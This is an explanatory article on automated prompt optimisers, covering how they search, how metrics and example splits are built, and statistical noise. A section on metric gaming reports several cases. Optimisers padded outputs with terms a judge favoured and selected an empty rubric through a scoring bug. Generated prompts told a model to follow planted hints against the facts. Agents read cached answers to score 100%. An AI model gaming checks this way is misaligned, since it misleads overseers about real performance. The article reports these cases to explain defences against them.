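# Automated prompt optimisation: how the tools work, and which tasks and failures they improve

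## What a prompt optimiser does

A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. The prompt usually contains instructions and the question or document at hand, sometimes with a few worked examples in between. A prompt optimiser is a program that revises the prompt without changing the model. It proposes new wordings, runs the model with each of them on examples with known answers, and keeps the wordings that score better.

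Suppose a software company gives each support ticket one or more of six labels: billing, login, bug, cancellation, feature request and other. A customer writes, "You charged me twice this month and now I can't sign in to see the invoice", which should be labelled billing and login. The company's first prompt is "Label this support ticket", followed by the ticket. The model might reply with an apology to the customer, with "Billing issue", or with the two labels in a form that the company's software cannot read. A person could rewrite the instruction, try it on some old tickets and rewrite it again, and an optimiser automates this process.

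To do this, the optimiser needs a model to run, a starting prompt, some tickets that staff have labelled, a metric and a budget. The metric is a function that scores each output, here 1 if the model's labels match the staff's exactly and 0 otherwise. The budget is usually a number of rollouts, each of which is one run of the system on one input, including the scoring.

### Why wording changes the score

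Models are sensitive to differences in wording that a human reader would pass over. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested instructions for Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% right answers and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines the two, gave 49.4%. The version of PaLM 2-L they tested had no extra training in following instructions, which probably made it more sensitive to wording than the models most people use now.

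Part of the explanation lies inside the model, which turns a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) followed twelve templates with the same meaning through small language models of up to about four billion parameters. The equivalent prompts moved apart as they passed through the layers, from a distance of nearly 0 to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B, whereas similar inputs to an image classifier mostly moved closer together. Multiplying that distance by how steeply the answer's log probability responds to small changes in the list gives an approximate cap on how far the results of two phrasings can differ. A high cap doesn't show that the distance causes the differences, but sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer.

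Another, more ordinary reason is that vague requests leave the model more to guess. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite 12,000 instructions ten ways each, a second answer all 132,000 versions, and a third grade the answers. The instructions with high and steady scores contained more technical terms ("algorithm", "protocol") and more explicit directions about the form of the answer ("compare and contrast"). In the ticket example, "Return every label from this list that applies, separated by commas" is more explicit than "Label this". Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across rewrites, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because an instruction that scores near the top of a 100-point scale has little room to vary.

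A prompt change can have large effects on single inputs and still make no difference on average. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 times each. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" moved the success rate by 61 percentage points in one direction on one question and by 63 points in the other direction on another, but the difference disappeared over all 198 questions. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered the overall result by 8.6 points on the strictest standard, which counts a question only if all 100 answers are right. On the looser standard of a simple majority, that effect was indistinguishable from chance.

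In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in per-example results across four models from two families. Most optimisers choose one prompt for every input, so they can't use all of this effect. If a phrasing fixes some cancellation tickets but breaks as many login tickets, the overall score doesn't improve. These optimisers can benefit only from the part of the effect that goes in the same direction for most inputs.

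Some tasks have no headroom, meaning that a better prompt cannot improve the results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 97–99% on the American law-school admission test whether they received no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained answer format.

### The objective

In words, the optimiser's job is to find the prompts with the highest expected score over the inputs that the task will bring, within a fixed number of rollouts and with the model's weights held fixed. (The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets.) Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the paper that introduced the optimiser of that name, write the problem for prompts and weights together. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, freezes the weights, which gives:

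$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to rollouts} \le B$$

Φ is the system, which may be a single model call or a pipeline in which one call's output feeds the next. Π stands for its prompts and Θ for its weights. The input x is a ticket, and m is the information used to grade the output, in this case the staff's labels. The metric μ returns a score between 0 and 1. 𝔼 is the average over 𝒯, all the tickets the company will receive, and B is the budget.

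Nobody can compute that average, because it covers tickets that customers have not written yet. An optimiser estimates it from a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and a prompt can score best on those by luck. Careful users therefore split their examples into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser proposes prompts using the training set and chooses among them using the validation set. The users then measure the chosen prompt once on the test set.

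The other difficulty is that a prompt is made of words. Ordinary neural-network training calculates which way to adjust each weight slightly to improve the score, but a word can't be moved one hundredth of the way from "label" to "classify". Companies that sell access to a model also usually keep its internals private. So most prompt optimisers treat the model as a black box, where a prompt goes in and a score comes out.

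Fine-tuning pursues the same objective by adjusting the model's weights while keeping the prompt fixed. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. They gave GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes weights according to scores, 24,000 rollouts on each of six tasks. Their prompt optimiser used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts and scored higher on five of the tasks. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%. They report that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so the comparison supports prompt optimisation at small budgets but doesn't show which approach is better at large ones.

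An optimised prompt is text that a person can read and correct, and it works on models whose owners will not release the weights. However, Sadrieh points out that the model's sensitivity to phrasing returns as soon as the optimised prompt is removed, and that each new task needs a new search.

### Generate-and-select, step by step

The simplest optimiser writes many candidate prompts, scores each and keeps the best. Chen breaks this into four stages: sampling examples, generating a prompt from them, scoring it and selecting the best. In this example, the company splits 120 labelled tickets into a training set of 40, a validation set of 30 and a test set of 50. The task and all the scores here are invented.

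The optimiser draws five training tickets at random, shows them with their labels to a model and asks for an instruction that would produce those labels. Two of the five have two labels each, and the model writes, "Return every label that applies, from this list, separated by commas." The optimiser runs that instruction on the 30 validation tickets and gets 23 right, or 77%, compared with 15, or 50%, for the company's original prompt. Another draw contains only single-label tickets, and the model writes, "Decide the customer's main problem and return that one label." That instruction gets 17 right. After twenty draws, the optimiser keeps the instruction that got 23 right. The company runs it once on the test set, where it gets 36 of 50 right, or 72%.

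That small drop is typical. A prompt that is right on 70% of all tickets will score more than eight points above or below that on a sample of 30 about a third of the time, and picking the highest of twenty scores favours candidates that got lucky on the sample. The optimiser got the rule about double labels from the examples. Only some draws contained the rule, which is why the method needs many candidates.

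Testing 20 candidates on 30 tickets each takes 600 rollouts. Chen also counts each call that writes a candidate as a rollout, which brings the total to 620, not including scoring the original prompt or running the final test. Nearly all of the money goes on validation, so the obvious way to save is to use a smaller validation set, but that makes the choice of winner less reliable.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. To save rollouts, APE scores all candidates on a small random subset of the data, drops the weak ones and runs further rollouts only on the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's InstructGPT on 24 small language tasks, giving the model five examples per task to write instructions from. Its instructions equalled or beat those of human prompt writers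 on all 24, averaging 0.81 against 0.75 over the middle half of the results. They also beat, on every task, an earlier method that had a model write an instruction without searching, which is good evidence that selecting among candidates helps. Zhou and colleagues then let a model write variations on the best candidates for further rounds. This improved the pool as a whole but barely changed the top score, and they left the option off by default.

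### What guides the next prompt

Tools differ mainly in the information behind each new prompt, which can be general rules, scores or written feedback.

Prompt improvers, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, rely on general rules about good prompts and usually do no scoring. For example, the agent that Xie and colleagues built replaces loose wording with the terms of the field, then adds explicit directions about steps and format. In their test on code generation, this cut the spread of scores between phrasings by 40.7%. On the tickets, an improver would probably add the list of labels and an output format, but it could not learn from the prompt alone that this company's staff put two labels on a ticket that describes two problems.

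APE and its successors rely on scores. APE uses them only to choose which candidate instructions to keep, whereas OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, also uses them to generate new ones. OPRO gives a model a "meta-prompt" that lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, together with three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. The model answers eight times, and OPRO scores the new instructions and adds them to the list for the next step. MIPROv2, an optimiser in the DSPy programming library, fits a statistical model to the scores to predict which combinations of instruction and worked examples will do well.

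On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, OPRO began from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on a sample of about 260 training problems. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", at 78.2%, and at step 107 "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", at 80.2%. With eight candidates a step, each scored on the whole sample, the last two points took up to 200,000 rollouts. The gains also depended on the model. With text-bison, a Google model that, unlike PaLM 2-L, had been trained to follow instructions, the best instruction reached 68.5% on the test problems, against 65.6% for the best baseline. When GPT-4 wrote the instructions for text-bison, the result was 62.7%, below the 64.4% of "Let's think step by step". These test figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models.

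ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA have a model read failed runs, describe what went wrong and propose a revised prompt, a process known as reflection. The written feedback can show what to change. For example, it might say that the model returned one label on every ticket that describes two problems, which a score of 57% would not reveal. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) distinguishes this explicit textual feedback from OPRO's indirect guidance by accuracy. *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey by Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction among tools for pipelines, grouping DSPy and MIPRO under numerical feedback and TextGrad under language feedback. GEPA uses both kinds, since it relies on scores to decide which revisions to keep. Reflection can also make prompts much longer. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, GEPA started from a single line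 asking for a search query and ended with a page of advice, including a warning against merely paraphrasing the user's question.

Honovich and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could infer an instruction from examples, and APE added search that November. In 2023, ProTeGi used written criticism to improve prompts, OPRO appeared in September, and DSPy extended the work from single prompts to pipelines. MIPRO followed in 2024 and GEPA in 2025. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes the newest variety, in which the optimiser is an AI agent that studies failures before it writes anything and keeps a file of lessons about what helped. On one task, such an agent chose a prompt it had never validated over the one with the best validation score. The chosen prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, against 49.3% for the other, but that difference is only four examples and may well be luck.

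Developers report large gains from these tools. For instance, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, from 53% to 65% over six benchmarks. But in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49% of the 72 runs scored below the plain prompt.

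## Preparing the metric and the examples

Zhang and colleagues say that so many of their runs scored below the plain prompt partly because each run had only 20 training questions, too few to tell a good candidate from a lucky one. An optimiser also optimises for whatever score its user supplies, even when the score is wrong. Much of the outcome therefore depends on work done before the first run: defining a correct output, turning that definition into a metric, and collecting and splitting examples.

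### Writing down what counts as correct

Two members of staff at the ticket company may label "The app crashes whenever I try to log in" differently, one as bug and the other as both bug and login. If the examples include both ways of labelling, no prompt can score 100%, and the optimiser will favour prompts that follow whichever is more common in the validation set. The company needs a written rule, such as "add login whenever the customer cannot sign in, whatever the cause", and somebody who knows the work to apply it. OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* likewise advises users who are not experts on their data to have an expert annotate it.

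The reference answers need checking too. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running optimisation loops for contract and compliance review. An import script had marked contracts as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from their records. The system correctly flagged one such contract for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but the metric counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

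In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) audited 74 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed evidence of a fault in the agent. Because Hu chose these tasks for their failures, the audit does not estimate how common defects are overall. But it is a good reason to check by hand any examples that every prompt fails before an optimiser learns from them.

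### Choosing a metric

| Metric | Example from the support desk | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | The labels are the same as the staff's | Gives nothing for an answer that is nearly right or worded differently |
| Test run by a program | Every label comes from the list of six | Passes a wrong answer that meets the condition |
| Overlap or similarity with a reference | Half marks for one label out of two | Rewards resemblance, and can fail a correct short answer |
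| Model judge with a rubric (a list of written criteria) | A drafted reply answers the customer's question politely | Rewards fluent text and favoured phrases |

Exact match and program tests give the same output the same score every time. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* recommends such metrics where possible, because an optimiser that picks worked examples with a noisy metric picks them partly by chance. But a repeatable metric can still be wrong. *Prompt Optimization for Language Models with DSPy GEPA*, Azarkhalili's tutorial for the Hugging Face cookbook, scores maths answers with a function that finds the last word containing a digit and compares the whole numbers. The function drops everything after a decimal point, so 14.9 passes when the answer is 14.4. It also turns any answer without digits into 0, so a model that picks option B gets full marks when the right option is C.

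Overlap measures can also reject correct answers. Wahi's system had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. The metric divided the number of words its quotation shared with the reviewer's by the number of words in either, and a result under 0.5 failed. If the reviewer marked 60 words and the system quoted only the 25 that mattered, it would score 25/60, or 0.42, and fail, although human reviewers judged such short quotations correct.

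When outputs have no single right answer, as with a drafted reply or a summary, a model judge is usually the only affordable option, and its scores tend to be too high. In one of Wahi's cases, the judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would run out of memory under sustained load, praising its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking for this with the false-pass rate, which is how often the judge passes work that failed. A team can calculate it by having people grade a sample of outputs and comparing their verdicts with the judge's.

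Rewriting the rubric may not fix a lenient judge. Wahi tried four rounds of tighter definitions and score caps, and the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores on 54 code repositories fell from 46% to 43%. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 52%. That gain is only five repositories, and another model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54, but changing the order takes almost no effort.

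### How an optimiser games a metric

An optimiser keeps any change that improves the metric, so where the metric does not match the task, it tends to raise the score without improving the work. In a case Wahi documents, a model judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

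In another case, the scoring code was at fault. The optimiser was improving the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the metric was the average distance from the human ratings. One revision replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, and it silently entered a 3 for each of them. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser selected the empty prompt. The ticket company would make the same mistake if its program filed every unreadable reply under "other". Unreadable replies should score zero. These cases are one engineer's accounts of private systems, mostly from single runs, so they show that such failures happen but give little evidence of how often.

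Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for the same behaviour on 148 writing instructions that a program can check. GPT-4o did the writing and GPT-5 revised the prompts. TextGrad changed a request for "at least 50" sentences into one for "exactly 65", which passes the checker more reliably but imposes a limit that nobody asked for. A model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for tricks of this kind and 37% of those from PrefPO, the team's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than either figure alone.

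With prompt optimisation, at least, a person can usually see how the metric is being exploited by reading the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave GEPA a deliberately flawed metric on multiple-choice questions. Half the questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the metric rewarded following the hint. The best prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on this metric and between 0.38 and 0.40 on true correctness. One of them told the model to look for validation code in the question and choose the answer it contained, even if that answer was factually wrong. When Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete such passages, the flawed score fell and the true score rose. In rare cases a prompt produced the behaviour without describing it. They had told the optimiser to look for exploits, because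 the models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens without that instruction.

Wahi adds two mechanical safeguards. The first is a set of fixed rules that check each proposed change before it takes effect, for example that the prompt still asks for the same output format. A model's approval cannot override these rules. The second is a "canary", an example that a system can pass only if it has access to the reference answer. The ticket company could plant a ticket about a refund with the reference label "feature request". If a prompt then scores 100%, that label has leaked to the model. In Wahi's early runs, agents with access to files found the cached answers and scored 47 out of 47 (100%) on a contract test, against 68.1% after Wahi removed that access. The test happened to contain a canary, which revealed the leak.

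### Returning feedback with the score

GEPA and other tools that use reflection work better when the metric returns an explanation along with the score. For the double-charge ticket, the feedback might read: "Returned billing. Staff chose billing and login, because the customer also cannot sign in." According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, GEPA copies this text word for word into the request for a new instruction. If the metric returns only a number, the model that writes the instruction receives only a stock sentence giving the score. The user then gets "a much weaker version" of GEPA, with no error message.

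The feedback can also be specific to one module of a pipeline. GEPA calls the metric once for the whole system and again for the module it is revising, passing along that module's inputs and outputs. The feedback can then identify a search query that was too narrow, whereas a score on the final answer would not show which step went wrong. DSPy's *Optimizers* notes that COPRO and MIPROv2, the library's other main instruction optimisers, may do better than GEPA on the same budget when no useful feedback exists, since they use only the score.

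Detailed feedback can also make a prompt too specific to the training problems. Azarkhalili's metric returned the correct answer and the full worked solution for each problem. The resulting prompt contains some general advice, but also the claim that if A beats B by 200 metres, B has run 800 metres. That is true only in a 1,000-metre race, and it seems to come from a single training problem.

### Splitting the examples

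The company should shuffle its tickets before dividing them into training and test sets. If it trained on the oldest and tested on the newest, a price rise in between could make the test set mostly about billing. Copies of the same ticket should go into the same set, or the test will partly measure memorisation. Wahi also kept the same proportion of passes and failures in both sets, and hid the test cases from the optimiser, including which ones had failed.

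The recommended split between training and validation examples depends on the tool. For prompt optimisers in general, DSPy's developers suggest using 20% for training and 80% for validation, the reverse of the usual practice in neural-network training. For GEPA, they advise using as much training data as possible and the smallest validation set that still resembles the real task, because GEPA learns from the training set and a small validation set leaves more budget for new prompts. If the user supplies no validation set, GEPA uses the training set for both purposes and logs a warning that the prompt will overfit, meaning that it will suit those examples better than new ones.

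### How much of the best score is luck

If a prompt is right on a share p of all inputs, its score on n randomly chosen examples varies around p with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About two thirds of such scores fall within one standard error of the prompt's true accuracy. Suppose an optimiser compares 15 prompts that are all exactly 70% accurate and reports the highest score. The largest of 15 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard errors above the mean, so the reported score will overstate the winning prompt's accuracy, on average, by the amounts in the last column.

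| Validation examples | Standard error at 70% | Expected overstatement, best of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 3.6 points |

With 20 examples, the optimiser would report a score of about 88% even if no prompt had improved. (The normal approximation is rough for so few examples, and an exact calculation gives nearly 87%.) The error grows slowly as candidates are added. GEPA's light, medium and heavy presets allow for 6, 12 and 18 candidates, which give multipliers of 1.27, 1.63 and 1.82. Zhang and colleagues let each method try about 100, which raises the multiplier to about 2.5. Adding examples reduces the error slowly too, since halving the standard error takes four times as many.

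This calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, as if each prompt were scored on its own random questions. An optimiser can instead score all candidates on the same questions. A hard set then lowers all the scores together, so its difficulty doesn't affect which prompt wins. Zhang and colleagues found that question difficulty explained between 19% and 91% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and task. If that share is s, the noise that separates one prompt from another is multiplied by √(1−s). The 18 points on 20 questions fall to about 16 when s is 19% and about 5 when it is 91%. Luck also accounts for less of the winner's lead when the candidates differ in quality.

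### How many examples to collect

DSPy's developers say that 30 examples often bring substantial value but that users should aim for at least 300. For individual optimisers, they recommend about 10 examples for BootstrapFewShot, which picks worked examples for the prompt, and 50 or more for the version that adds a random search. For long runs of MIPROv2, they recommend 200 or more to prevent overfitting. OpenAI sets no minimum for its datasets tool and says only that better annotations give better results.

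With 30 examples split 20/80, the validation set has 24, and the best of 15 equally good prompts can look up to 16 points better than it is. That many examples are enough to catch a prompt that leaves out double labels or returns an unreadable format, but not to choose between two decent wordings. With 300 examples, the overestimate falls to about 5 points. These counts exclude the test set, which needs additional examples. Wahi skips the test set when there are fewer than 20 cases, because a single changed answer moves the score on a test set of four to eight cases by 12 to 25 points.

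### The choices that remain

Even with a good metric and enough data, a team still has to guess several settings. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is why few teams use automated optimisation. They cite *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey covering 53 deployed agents, in which 9% used prompt optimisers such as DSPy, 45% had prompts that people drafted with a model's help, and 34% had prompts written entirely by hand. Nie and colleagues describe the 9% as including simple model-assisted tuning, but the survey counts that separately. Practitioners interviewed for the survey said they preferred methods they could control and interpret. Neither paper tests why adoption is low, so it is only a hypothesis that the need to guess settings explains it.

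Nie and colleagues tested whether it matters what the optimiser starts from, how much of each run it sees, and how many examples it reads before each revision. On eight reasoning tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, they showed the optimiser one, three or five examples at a time. One example worked best for recommending films (89%, against 68% for three), while five worked best for questions about causes (53%, against 38% for one). No number of examples was best on every task, though the ranking on any single task is uncertain because each setting had three trials and some standard errors were above 10 points.

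Their largest comparison shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a finding. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the code around an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, under 18 combinations of settings, and they scored each result on 15 terminal tasks. The scores ranged from 33% to 80%. But with 15 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 13 points, and the scores of 18 equally good systems with independent errors would be expected to span about 47 points, as these did. Because all 18 were scored on the same tasks, chance alone should produce a somewhat narrower range, so some of the differences may be real, but 15 tasks are too few to show which.

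## Testing whether a better prompt can help

A full optimisation run can take thousands of rollouts, and for some combinations of model and task no prompt would improve the score enough to justify the run. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) defines headroom as the best score that any prompt could reach minus the baseline score, with the model, its settings and the scoring unchanged. Nobody can observe that best score, because there is always another prompt to try. Finding a better prompt only shows that the headroom is at least as large as the gain.

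How far a baseline score falls short of 100% is a poor guide to how much a better prompt can raise it. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek got 85.2% right with a one-line prompt and 90.8% with GEPA's prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, DeepSeek started lower, at 81.5% on a word-overlap measure, and scored 80.9% with GEPA's prompt. Qwen gained 7.6 points on the mathematics and nothing on HotpotQA, where GEPA returned the original prompt.

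So a team has to try some prompts to find out whether a better one would help. Zhang and colleagues found that 49% of their runs scored below the plain prompt. Based on their experiments, they offer two cheap tests to do before a full run.

### Six optimisers on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared a zero-shot baseline with six methods: APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder, a "DSPy-style" method and their own, PROSE. EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder keep a population of prompts and create new ones by combining and altering the best. The "DSPy-style" method was a simple bootstrap that adds worked examples to the prompt. PROSE splits a prompt into role, task, constraints, examples and format, so that it can change one part without changing the others. It also favours prompts that score consistently and avoid very bad answers, but it was no more robust than the simpler methods.

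The tasks came from four public datasets. Feedback Bench and HelpSteer2 grew out of work on judging the quality of answers, WildBench contains hard requests from real users, and XSum consists of news articles to be summarised in one sentence. Each method ran three times per task, with 20 training questions and 100 test questions each time, for a total of 72 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025.

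The 49% is 35 of those 72 runs. The paper's conclusion applies the figure to only three of the tasks, but those account for 54 runs, and no whole number out of 54 comes to 49%. Even if every optimised prompt were exactly as good as the plain one, about half the runs would score below it by chance, so the figure doesn't show that optimisation does harm half the time. Giummarra and colleagues measured how much the gap between two prompts varies from question to question, and found standard deviations of 18 to 32 points. A gap measured on 100 questions therefore has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, so a loss of a point or two in a single run is weak evidence that the optimised prompt is worse.

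On HelpSteer2, by contrast, all six methods beat the baseline of 68.0, and the best reached 74.8. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 runs fell below the baseline, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks (65%) did, so the average effect on those tasks may have been slightly negative.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the format of the answer. On HelpSteer2, the model could produce the structured format that scored well but did not do so by default, and asking for it in the prompt was enough. Asking for a format, such as a comma-separated list of labels, does not help a model that already uses it or one that cannot keep to it. In the later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues add that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes differently worded prompts lead to nearly the same output. Rewording would then change little unless it asked for something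 different. This seems at odds with the 60-point swings that Meincke and colleagues saw on single questions, though those swings cancelled out on average.

One success in four tasks is weak support for a general rule, and the other evidence is mixed. GEPA's winning mathematics prompt for DeepSeek fits the explanation well, since it told the model to give only the boxed answer, as an exact value instead of a decimal, and specified the form of multiple-choice answers. For Qwen, however, Giummarra and colleagues attribute the gain to more correct answers, with the largest improvement in intermediate algebra. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that optimisation helped most on complex and open-ended tasks, including grade-school maths and questions about Microsoft's Copilot help pages. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compares the effects of single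 edits across types of task. Format is probably one of several sources of room for improvement.

### The same tasks on another model

Zhang and colleagues repeated all 72 runs on Nova Lite, a small Amazon model. The table gives the zero-shot scores and how far each method scored above or below them.

| Method | Feedback Bench | HelpSteer2 | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 80.4 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 73.5 |
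| APE | +0.7 | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| OPRO | +1.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| EvoPrompt | +0.6 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| PromptBreeder | −0.2 | +2.1 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| DSPy-style | +0.6 | −1.6 | −4.4 | −0.2 |
| PROSE | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Of the 24 results, 14 are below the baseline, 7 above and 3 equal to it. On HelpSteer2, where every method improved Haiku's score, five of the six lowered Nova Lite's. Nova Lite also had a higher baseline there, at 70.7 against Haiku's 68.0. This would be expected if Nova Lite already used something closer to the right format, but Zhang and colleagues' scores alone cannot confirm it. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than the 2 to 3 points of noise in a single run, though averaging over repeats removes some of that noise.

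Zhang and colleagues present their results as a test of the assumptions behind TextGrad and DSPy, but they left out the tools people actually use. They never ran TextGrad, and their simple bootstrap is very different from MIPROv2 or GEPA. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) partly fills the gap, with 141 runs of six optimisers, including MIPROv2 and GEPA, on eight newer models and 559 chess puzzles. MIPROv2 fell below the baseline more often than not. SIMBA, another DSPy optimiser, had the largest average gain, but most of that came from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which overtook two models that had started above it. Results still depend on the model even with these tools, so a headroom test on one model is weak evidence about another.

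### The headroom test

The first of Zhang and colleagues' two tests takes about ten minutes and costs about $5:

1. Write 10 to 20 varied candidate prompts, usually by asking a model for them.
2. Score each candidate and the plain prompt on the same 20 or so training questions.
3. If the best candidate beats the plain prompt by at least 2 points, go on to a full optimisation. If not, stop.

Suppose the support company runs this test with 15 candidate prompts and its plain prompt on 20 training tickets, which takes 320 rollouts. In this invented example, the plain prompt, "Label this support ticket", gets 10 tickets right, and the candidates get between 8 and 16. The best candidate lists the six labels, asks for every label that applies and asks for commas between them. It scores 30 percentage points higher than the plain prompt. The failures it fixes are mostly missing second labels and unreadable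 replies, which those instructions address, so the reason for the gain is clear.

If the company had already polished its prompt, that prompt might get 15 of the 20 tickets right and the best of the 15 candidates 17. The gain is 10 points, five times the threshold, so under the 2-point rule the company should optimise. But luck alone can put the best of 15 equally good prompts 5 to 15 points ahead on 20 tickets. With exact-match scoring, the smallest possible gain is one ticket, or 5 points, so the rule is met if any of the 15 candidates gets even one more ticket right than the company's prompt.

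Finer-grained scores reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. With the spreads that Giummarra and colleagues measured, the best of 15 equally good prompts would score about 5 to 9 points above the baseline on 20 questions by chance alone. In one of their runs, SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions placed before the prompt, raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the questions it used for selection. On 500 new questions, the optimised instructions scored 3.2 points below the baseline.

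The evidence also doesn't establish 2 points as the right threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested four tasks on two models, and only one of the eight combinations showed a clear gain. On Nova Lite, the best result for HelpSteer2 was 2.1 points above the baseline, so the same rule applied to the test scores would count that task as having headroom, even though five of the six methods lowered the score.

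The repair that takes the least compute is to test the winner again on fresh examples. The company runs the best candidate and its own current prompt on the 30 validation tickets and counts only the tickets where their results differ. If the candidate fixes nine tickets and breaks one, it is probably better, since two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If it fixes four and breaks three, the 10-point gain was most likely luck. This check adds 60 rollouts to the 320, and it matters much more than whether the threshold is 2 points or 5.

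The test can also miss a possible gain, because 15 general rewrites are a weak search. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) gives an example from a financial-analysis task with GPT-6. ESPO, an optimiser that proposes rewrites and then screens them by resampling, adopted none and scored 0.702 against a baseline of 0.704. GEPA's prompt scored 0.844 with the same model and task. About a quarter of that gain came from a section in which GEPA had reconstructed the grader's rules from its feedback, but the rest remained when Yang and Li deleted the section. They had only 20 held-out examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, if quick rewrites show no gain in the headroom test, a method that bases its rewrites on the failures may find one. A team with a lot at stake could have a model read ten failed tickets and write a few more candidates before giving up.

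Sometimes the failures already show that a better prompt won't help, so there is no need to run the test. When Yang and Li capped the model's output at 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the score fell to 0.15. Scores stayed low with all six prompting methods they tried, because the answers were cut off before they were finished. Raising the cap is a simple change, but a prompt search cannot make it.

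### Why prompts must differ by more than the noise

The headroom test is based on the best candidate, whereas Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, look at how much all the candidates differ. They argue that an optimiser can learn only if some prompts are really better than others and the difference is large enough to detect despite the randomness of the model's answers.

Take one question and N prompts, and let prompt n have a true success rate of pₙ on that question. Nobody knows pₙ, so the optimiser runs each prompt M times and records the share of right answers, r̂ₙ. That share varies around pₙ with variance pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M. The spread of the N recorded shares is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The expected average of the squares is the average of pₙ² plus the average noise variance. The expected square of the average is p̄², where p̄ is the average of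 the true rates, plus 1/N of the average noise variance. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{expected spread} = \underbrace{\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{w}{M}}_{\text{noise in the answers}} + \underbrace{s^2}_{\text{real differences between prompts}}$$

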